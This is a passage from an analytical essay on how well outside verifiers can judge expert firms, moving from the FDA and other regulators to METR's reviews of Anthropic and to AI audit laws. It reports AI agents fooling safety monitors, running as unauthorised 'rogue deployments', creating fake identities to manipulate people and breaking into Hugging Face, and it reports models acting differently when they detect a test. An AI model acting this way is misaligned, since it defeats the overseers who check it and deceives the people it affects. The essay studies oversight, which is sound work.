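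The 1962 law followed the FDA's most famous success, its handling of thalidomide. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer trained in medicine and pharmacology, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated complaints from the company. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey had not predicted birth defects at first, but she knew enough to see that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, and the FDA could keep it off the market until the company did.

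The FDA's record is much less impressive after approval. In 2000 a trial of the painkiller Vioxx found several times as many heart attacks among its users as among patients taking an older drug. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that the older drug had protected patients' hearts. Negotiations over the warning label lasted until 2002, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. The FDA generally could not order a new safety trial or a label change for a drug already on sale until Congress gave it those powers in 2007. Its position was much weaker than before approval, when it could keep a drug off the market until its questions were answered, because Merck could keep selling Vioxx while the argument continued. The agency's safety staff also complained that their colleagues who approved drugs had too much influence.

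People who doubt the FDA's independence often point to its funding. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees, which now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its human drugs programme. In return, the FDA aims to finish most reviews by fixed deadlines, and it renegotiates the terms with industry every five years. Unlike firms in Gujarat's old audit system, drug companies cannot choose another reviewer, and they owe the application fee whatever the FDA decides. The fees also pay for reviewers whom Congress might not otherwise fund, which helps close the expertise gap.

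The deadlines are probably more of a concern than the money. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and reviewers may leave the hardest cases until last, which would produce a similar pattern. If the association is real, haste seems a more likely cause than loyalty to industry, but industry helped to negotiate the deadlines.

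The FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is harder to defend. In 2020 the agency asked a committee of outside experts whether the drug's one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced. The agency approved the drug anyway because it removed a protein from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Congressional investigators later criticised the FDA's unusually close collaboration with the manufacturer, Biogen.

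Specialists had explained the weakness to officials who understood it, so neither an information gap nor an expertise gap can explain the decision. The decision resembles the disputes at the FAA in which managers overruled technical staff. But Biogen's influence may have been only one reason for it, because patients' groups had campaigned hard for the drug and some officials sincerely thought that people with a fatal disease should be able to try it. The FDA's in-house scientists did not prevent the approval, but their published reviews and the committee's vote showed outsiders that the agency had gone against much of its expert advice.

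### How the four regulators compare

| Regulator | Expertise | Power to demand evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | Few long-serving specialists | Could order safety checks, but could not make old plants meet new standards | Part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
| MMS | Many inspectors thought their training inadequate | Could refuse permits, but received no mandatory reports of near misses | Also responsible for leasing and revenue |
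| New York Fed | Some examiners lacked seniority or training | Broad access to banks' records and staff | Examiners worked inside the banks |
| FDA | Specialists in most relevant fields | Strong before approval, much weaker afterwards until 2007 | Companies pay much of the cost but cannot choose their reviewer |

The New York Fed had excellent access and still seems to have deferred, so access alone is probably not enough. The FDA's record suggests that a verifier can cope with a much better-informed firm if it has expertise and can refuse approval until it gets the evidence it wants. But these regulators differ in several ways, so it is impossible to say how much each advantage contributes. Drugs are also easier to test than many other products, since the FDA can require a trial with thousands of patients, while nobody can run a controlled trial of nuclear accidents or financial crises.

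A more basic problem with learning from these inquiries is that governments usually order them after something has gone wrong. Suppose that nine in ten regulators of complicated industries have a wide expertise gap, and that the gap has no effect on accidents. Nine in ten inquiries would still find a wide gap, and it would look like a cause. Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, while the regulator may have had hundreds to consider. The 787 and 737 MAX cases have the same weakness.

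After the Deepwater Horizon report, the American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil and gas companies, objected to judging a whole industry by a "single incident", according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The objection has some merit, but the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling also had evidence from outside the accident. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate. Those figures suggest that companies were underreporting injuries and that the danger was not confined to one well. They do not show that the regulator's lack of expertise was responsible.

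Comparisons with places that escaped disaster are more informative. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the centre of the 2011 earthquake and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. NISA's failings therefore did not make a meltdown inevitable, and the firm's choices mattered a great deal. Still, a competent regulator might have made TEPCO take the precautions that Onagawa's owner took voluntarily.

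The selection problem also affects the FDA's reputation. The agency's harmful approvals eventually become visible, but most people never hear about a dangerous drug that it rejected or a useful one that it delayed. Kelsey's decision is famous because other countries allowed thalidomide, which showed what would have happened if she had accepted the company's evidence.

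## What outside reviewers of frontier AI have been able to see and judge

No government agency certifies AI models before release the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Frontier AI developers, the companies building systems at or near the most capable level, mostly decide what outsiders may examine. Unlike the inquiries into Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon, outside reviews of these companies' models have not followed a catastrophe, so hindsight doesn't distort them. But without a catastrophe, nobody yet knows whether the reviewers' reassuring conclusions were right.

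### Levels of access

| Access to | What a reviewer can learn | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The public version of a model | How it answers questions and performs on tests | What it could do without its safeguards |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What someone who got past the safeguards could make it do | Why it behaves as it does |
| Its written reasoning, or "chain of thought" | The steps it writes down before answering | Any reasoning it does not write down |
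| Its internal workings and earlier versions | How it processes information, and how training changed it | How the company uses and monitors it |
| Training records, monitoring logs and internal documents | What the company did and what it found | Anything nobody recorded, or that the reviewer did not know to ask for |
| Staff | Which records exist and what they mean | Whatever the staff have not noticed |

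Companies combine these levels in different ways. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company reduces the safeguards on models it gives to outside testers of hacking ability. These testers can learn a lot about a model while learning very little about the company.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An outsider testing the public version of Claude could not have found this gap, because the public doesn't use those platforms.

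In January 2026, Miles Brundage and co-authors wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims were accurate. They thought AI received less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

### METR's reviews of 2025 and 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews what companies say about their risks. Its repeated reviews of Anthropic are probably the best record of how an outside verifier's judgement of one AI developer has changed over time. Several of them concern misaligned behaviour, meaning model behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions.

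| Published | Question | What the company could keep out of print | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 help cause a catastrophe through sabotage? | Parts of its own report and some of its answers to METR | Low risk |
| March 2026 | The same question about Claude Opus 4.6 | Parts of its own report | Very low but not negligible risk |
| May 2026 | Could Opus 4.6 cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Internal evidence behind its report | Very low risk, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
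| May 2026 | Could AI agents start running without permission inside four companies? | Non-public evidence it had not approved | Plausible on a small scale |
| 5 November 2026 | Could Anthropic's July models cause a catastrophe by automating research? | Any non-public information | Low risk, but the models may have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's own research? | Any non-public information | Yes, and the models are probably improving about twice as fast as before |

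For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its unredacted report, a critique by its internal stress-testing team, and sample data from its tests. METR also interviewed key employees and sent the company a checklist of assumptions that the review's conclusion would depend on. METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the software that monitors for misbehaviour, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

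METR thought Anthropic's redactions were small and reasonable. The redactions mainly affected one conclusion, that the low rating also applied to Opus 4.1. METR accepted that conclusion based on redacted information, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues with Anthropic's report. The published review lists 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in between. The exchange presumably improved the report, but it also means the published list is a poor guide to the quality of Anthropic's original report. For each of its next two reviews, METR published assessments of both the report it first received and the corrected version.

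METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026, about a month after the date of Anthropic's report. METR again saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was available to anyone, and came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

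In May, METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not dangerously automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what it had learned since, including from its own tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring that it did not publish, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

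A reviewer that finds a single miscounted answer is clearly reading the evidence closely. METR could also test some claims for itself. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

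For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the release of the non-public evidence. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, dates the assessment to the month beginning 16 February and counts 44 documented incidents of misaligned behaviour.

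METR concluded that models at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the company's permission. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that the researcher inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions and unmonitored computing jobs, but also found that frontier models were very bad at key steps. The companies probably did not want METR's conclusion, which is weak evidence that they did not control its judgement.

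### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and a review of its automated research section on 5 November.

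METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the second review, drew on eleven weeks of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, which is roughly half a year's work for one person. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

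METR based its main estimate on an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' scores on standard tests. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of the tests had clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

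Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check how METR interpreted it. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

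A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, and acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Unless Anthropic changes its mind, no qualified outsider can review METR's complete file the way an international panel was largely able to review the FAA's file on the 737 MAX.

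METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reviewer can add by reading both the public and private versions of a document. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

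The public statement may well have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR could point this out only because it had seen the information Anthropic omitted.

### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, which lets outside evaluators use a developer's internal tools, documents and models much as its staff do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems, which is close to a definition of the expertise gap. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also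 working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

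These terms look better for METR than those of the assessment it published three weeks later, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. That assessment began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The size of the improvement will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories, because much useful evidence could count as a detail of how a model is built.

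The arrangement should narrow the information gap, and it might narrow the expertise gap too. Evaluators who sit near the engineers for months can pick up some of the tacit knowledge Downer described and hear about records they would not have known to request. But if METR works from the same information as Anthropic's risk teams, it may overlook the same problems, as Boeing's delegates did with the 787 battery. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the New York Fed's examiners seem to have deferred to banks despite excellent access.

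Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability seems harder to achieve than expertise, because another team can't repeat an analysis of data it isn't allowed to see.

### Other developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, while an employee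 can look around more freely.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This restriction on publishing protects OpenAI against misunderstood remarks but makes conversations with staff less useful as evidence, especially when an employee thinks the company is wrong.

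METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can sample versions of the model saved during training and read monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. It is harder for a firm to steer a verifier towards favourable evidence when the verifier chooses what to examine, although OpenAI and METR had already agreed which training run to study. Goodfire examines models' internal workings. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.

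METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not list xAI or any Chinese developer. The published record therefore covers only companies that volunteered, and it would be risky to assume that the others are similar.

### What governments have seen

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models and safeguards for several developers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had given the British testers prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Government specialists can therefore find security flaws that a developer has missed. But testing safeguards reveals less about a company's training decisions or its internal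 use of AI than METR's reviews do.

Government testers can also misjudge the systems they test. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how AI agents created fake human identities during the British institute's own security tests and used them to try to manipulate people.

A White House official told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that the AI companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. Congress and the FAA justified delegation in aviation with much the same reasoning. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, objected to Curi that voluntary openness depends on the companies' goodwill, which he didn't think was enough.

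Legislators have seen less than the technical reviewers. In August 2026 US Representative Casar asked Anthropic about several security incidents involving its models. He complained in a second letter that the company had not released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). One of his questions was how often Anthropic's internal models had acted outside the isolated environments meant to contain them.

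### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators such as METR the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development. The blogger SE Gyges disagreed in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to the company, too small and too easy to dismiss.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

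METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders invest in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that anyone meant the money for METR from the start.

METR's lack of authority seems the most serious of these objections, though Gyges ranks it last. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel a government examiner. METR has some protection because it could publicize its removal, which would embarrass a company that had promised outside scrutiny. But an evaluator that wants to stay might choose its words carefully, as examiners at the New York Fed reportedly did. There is little sign of this so far, since some of METR's published criticism has been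 blunt.

METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs. Critics had also pointed out that a lead investigator of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community is small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right, which explains why the ties exist but doesn't make them harmless. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments, which should help with staffing.

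*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR also let OpenAI review its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. METR's Lucas Sato defended this by saying that the evaluation was not meant as robust formal oversight and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Gyges's argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison with bank regulation than against METR's own account of its work.

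Ajeya Cotra raises a different problem, which would remain even if METR were completely independent. She says in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) that she ran the process behind the Frontier Risk Report, so she is not an outside critic. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that other researchers need to see the evidence so they can argue about what it means.

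Anthropic answers Cotra's objection by saying that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Sharing secrets carries risks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic's answer only partly meets the objection. Readers can trust a reviewer's conclusion without seeing the evidence if the reviewer uses a method that others have tested, and this field doesn't have one yet.

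### Where AI differs from aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer designs its product part by part, so its engineers can in principle explain what each part is for. AI developers train a network on huge amounts of data and then have to investigate what it has learned. METR wrote that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence on acceleration. Even if an evaluator understood as much as the company, there would therefore still be a good deal that neither understood. Boeing and its regulator both failed to understand the danger of the 787 battery, but researchers elsewhere already knew about it. For some questions about AI, there may be no outside experts who know the answer.

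Testing is also less reliable for AI models than for batteries, because a model can pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was that this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Running more tests does not solve the problem if the model behaves well in each one because it recognizes the test.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help reviewers, but a model may not write everything down. In the 2025 pilot, METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited, but this reason weakens as models improve.

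The lack of standards makes mistakes harder to expose. Boeing had given a numerical estimate of how often a 787 battery would fail, so two early failures could show that the estimate was wrong. Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" is much harder to disprove. Anthropic could raise its rating from "very low" to "low" without anyone being able to tell whether the earlier rating had been a mistake, because the models had also changed.

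AI models also change faster than reviewers can assess them. Certifying an aircraft design takes years, and the design can't enter service until the FAA approves it. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's July 2026 models about 14 and 16 weeks later, and Anthropic did not need METR's approval to use them.

Some differences between AI and aviation favour the verifier. Running a test on an AI model thousands of times costs far less than destroying jet engines, and several companies build similar models, so reviewers can compare them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. The FAA had no comparable set of rival systems to check MCAS against.

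### Capture, dependence or neither

METR's record does not show capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, capture requires a shift towards the firm, but METR's published criticism became sharper between October 2025 and May 2026, as its access grew. METR found errors in Anthropic's evidence and defeated the company's monitors, which a reviewer that accepts whatever the firm says would be unlikely to do.

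However, in four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. An independent reviewer would also have agreed if the conclusion was right, so this is weak evidence about whether METR was independent. A company can also easily accept criticism when nothing depends on it. None of these reviews could have stopped a release, so METR has not faced the kind of decision on which the FAA or NISA might have yielded to the companies they regulated.

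The evidence for dependence is much stronger. Anthropic chose METR, controls its access and can remove evidence from what it publishes. Gyges finds it strange to call this regulatory capture, arguing that METR was never a regulator and never independent. The claim about independence goes too far, since METR does reach its own conclusions and publish unwelcome ones. But readers can't see most of the evidence behind its most important recent estimate, and only Anthropic can release it.

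Cultural capture is the hardest possibility to rule out. METR's staff and Anthropic's move in the same social circles, and the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments badly underestimated their own bias. But it isn't obvious which way a shared outlook would bias METR. According to Curi, some people criticise METR for its ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. An evaluator with that outlook might exaggerate risks instead of excusing them.

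The direction of any bias may also depend on the question. Anthropic has a clear interest in hearing that its models are safe to use. But Amodei, its chief executive, had already called for the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up AI research, and Anthropic told the British MPs that it broadly agreed with METR's estimate. The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before supported what Amodei was already saying, so it is weaker evidence of METR's independence than its alarming content might suggest.

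## How AI audit laws and proposals deal with the gap

METR reviews only developers that agree to be reviewed. But in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California has since passed two laws on who may audit AI, and a bill in Congress would license verifiers. Nobody has yet completed an audit under any of these schemes, so there is only their wording to assess.

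### What the laws and bills require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computation. From January 2028, they must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

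California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The final text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Its companion law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for recognising some auditors as expert in assessing AI risks.

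Virginia's HB 797 only commissions a study. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that a commission on technology will recommend how the state could license auditors, and that legislators should have a bill to consider in early 2027. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California measures.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require a yearly compliance audit of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and whether they had followed their own plans. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no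 action on the bill since its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so it might displace the Illinois audits before they start.

Anthropic drafted its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

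In the European Union, outside evaluation depends largely on a voluntary code. Developers that sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU code |
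|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in 2028 | Law; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee | Voluntary |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, under rules still to be written | No set arrangement |
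| Who accredits | Nobody | State registers auditors and recognises some as expert | Nobody | Department of Commerce | Nobody |
| Guaranteed access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary materials, staff and systems | After release, the most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Facts about the auditor, not the audit | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report, with official review of disputed redactions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
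| Expertise required | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with frontier-safety specialists | A team with the necessary knowledge between them | Same as Illinois | Qualifications that the department approves | Knowledge of the risk and experience of testing models |

### How the designs handle the four routes

A firm with greater expertise than its verifier can select the evidence, help define what the verifier checks, make the verifier anxious about access, and benefit from its deference. The Illinois audit does least about the firm's influence over what is checked. The developer writes the framework, and the auditor reports whether the developer has followed it. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover and requires the auditor to assess internal controls, but it does not require the auditor to assess whether the developer's risk thresholds are sensible,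 so a developer that sets itself an easy standard can pass.

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would propose its own tests and methods, subject to the department's approval, and would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore not set the standard. But this judgment is much harder than checking compliance, and there is no agreed way to make it, so the verifier would have the most discretion where it needed the most expertise.

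California's standards will come partly from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies also helped write the aircraft battery standard that did not cover part of the danger on the 787. Engineers from competing companies may notice when a proposal favors one company, but they are less likely to object to a lenient standard that benefits all of them.

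The developer's power to select evidence depends on what the auditor can ask for. Illinois guarantees access to materials, while the FRONTIER Act also guarantees access to staff and systems. Access to staff matters because they know which records exist. Licensed verifiers would also have to report any material limits on their access, and AB 1405 requires the same of California's auditors. These reports help readers, but they can include only the limits that the auditor noticed.

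Compulsory audits remove the auditor's fear that the developer will shut out all reviewers, but not the fear of losing next year's contract. Banning fees that depend on results doesn't reduce that fear. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of these schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund.

The FRONTIER Act has some counterweights. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the department could order another assessment to check the findings. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, and possibly to flag every possible problem. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes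 except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection would weaken another reason to be careful, though few organisations might accept the work without it.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition will help if developers want the verifier whose approval customers and insurers value most, but if they only want a licence holder's signature, they will probably look for the most lenient verifier.

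A verifier needs enough expertise to argue with the developer's staff instead of deferring to them. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", but the developer initially decides whether an auditor has it, and may benefit from choosing a weak one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would examine the qualifications of a verifier's staff and could consult expert panels. Officials would be judging the verifier instead of the model, which is one step further from the technology than Downer's second-order regulation. The 2020 aviation Act similarly required the FAA to approve each of Boeing's delegates. The department would also have to revoke a licence when a verifier's methods became obsolete, but it couldn't tell when that had happened unless it kept up with the field.

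Most of the detailed rules in these texts protect auditors' independence. The rules on expertise mostly require auditors to have it, and do little to create more of it.

Even the rules on independence are incomplete. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the developer during an audit, and bars anyone from auditing work they were responsible for at the developer within the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, which might have discouraged favours like those at the American patent office, but legislators dropped that ban. The rule against auditing one's own recent work excludes some of the people who know the developer's systems best, which reduces the expertise available to the auditor. It may still be worth having, since those people would be judging their former colleagues.

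AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its tests of independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, but accountants developed them mainly for work very different from judging whether an AI model is safe.

### Industry's influence on the rules

Developers can also affect audits earlier, by influencing the law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss), 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, 9 information management, and 7 cultural capture through status. The experts mostly worried that AI companies would face weak rules or none.

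Those counts show which channels the experts had noticed, but they don't measure how often those channels changed a decision. The interviews also took place before the laws described here.

Companies' efforts have since become easier to see. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill while trade groups criticised it. Anthropic went further in a leaked bill, drafting rules for its own verifiers. The bill is good evidence of an attempt to set the agenda, but not of capture under the Carpenter and Moss test, because Congress has not adopted it. Anthropic responded to criticism by promising to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws.

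SB 813 became weaker as it passed through the California legislature. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source and describes a version with a dedicated AI safety commission. According to a California Assembly analysis, this commission would have written both minimum and more demanding standards for assessing AI systems. The final law gives an existing agency a narrower job, mainly setting criteria for auditors. Either lobbying or a wish to save money could explain the change.

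### AI Assurance Levels

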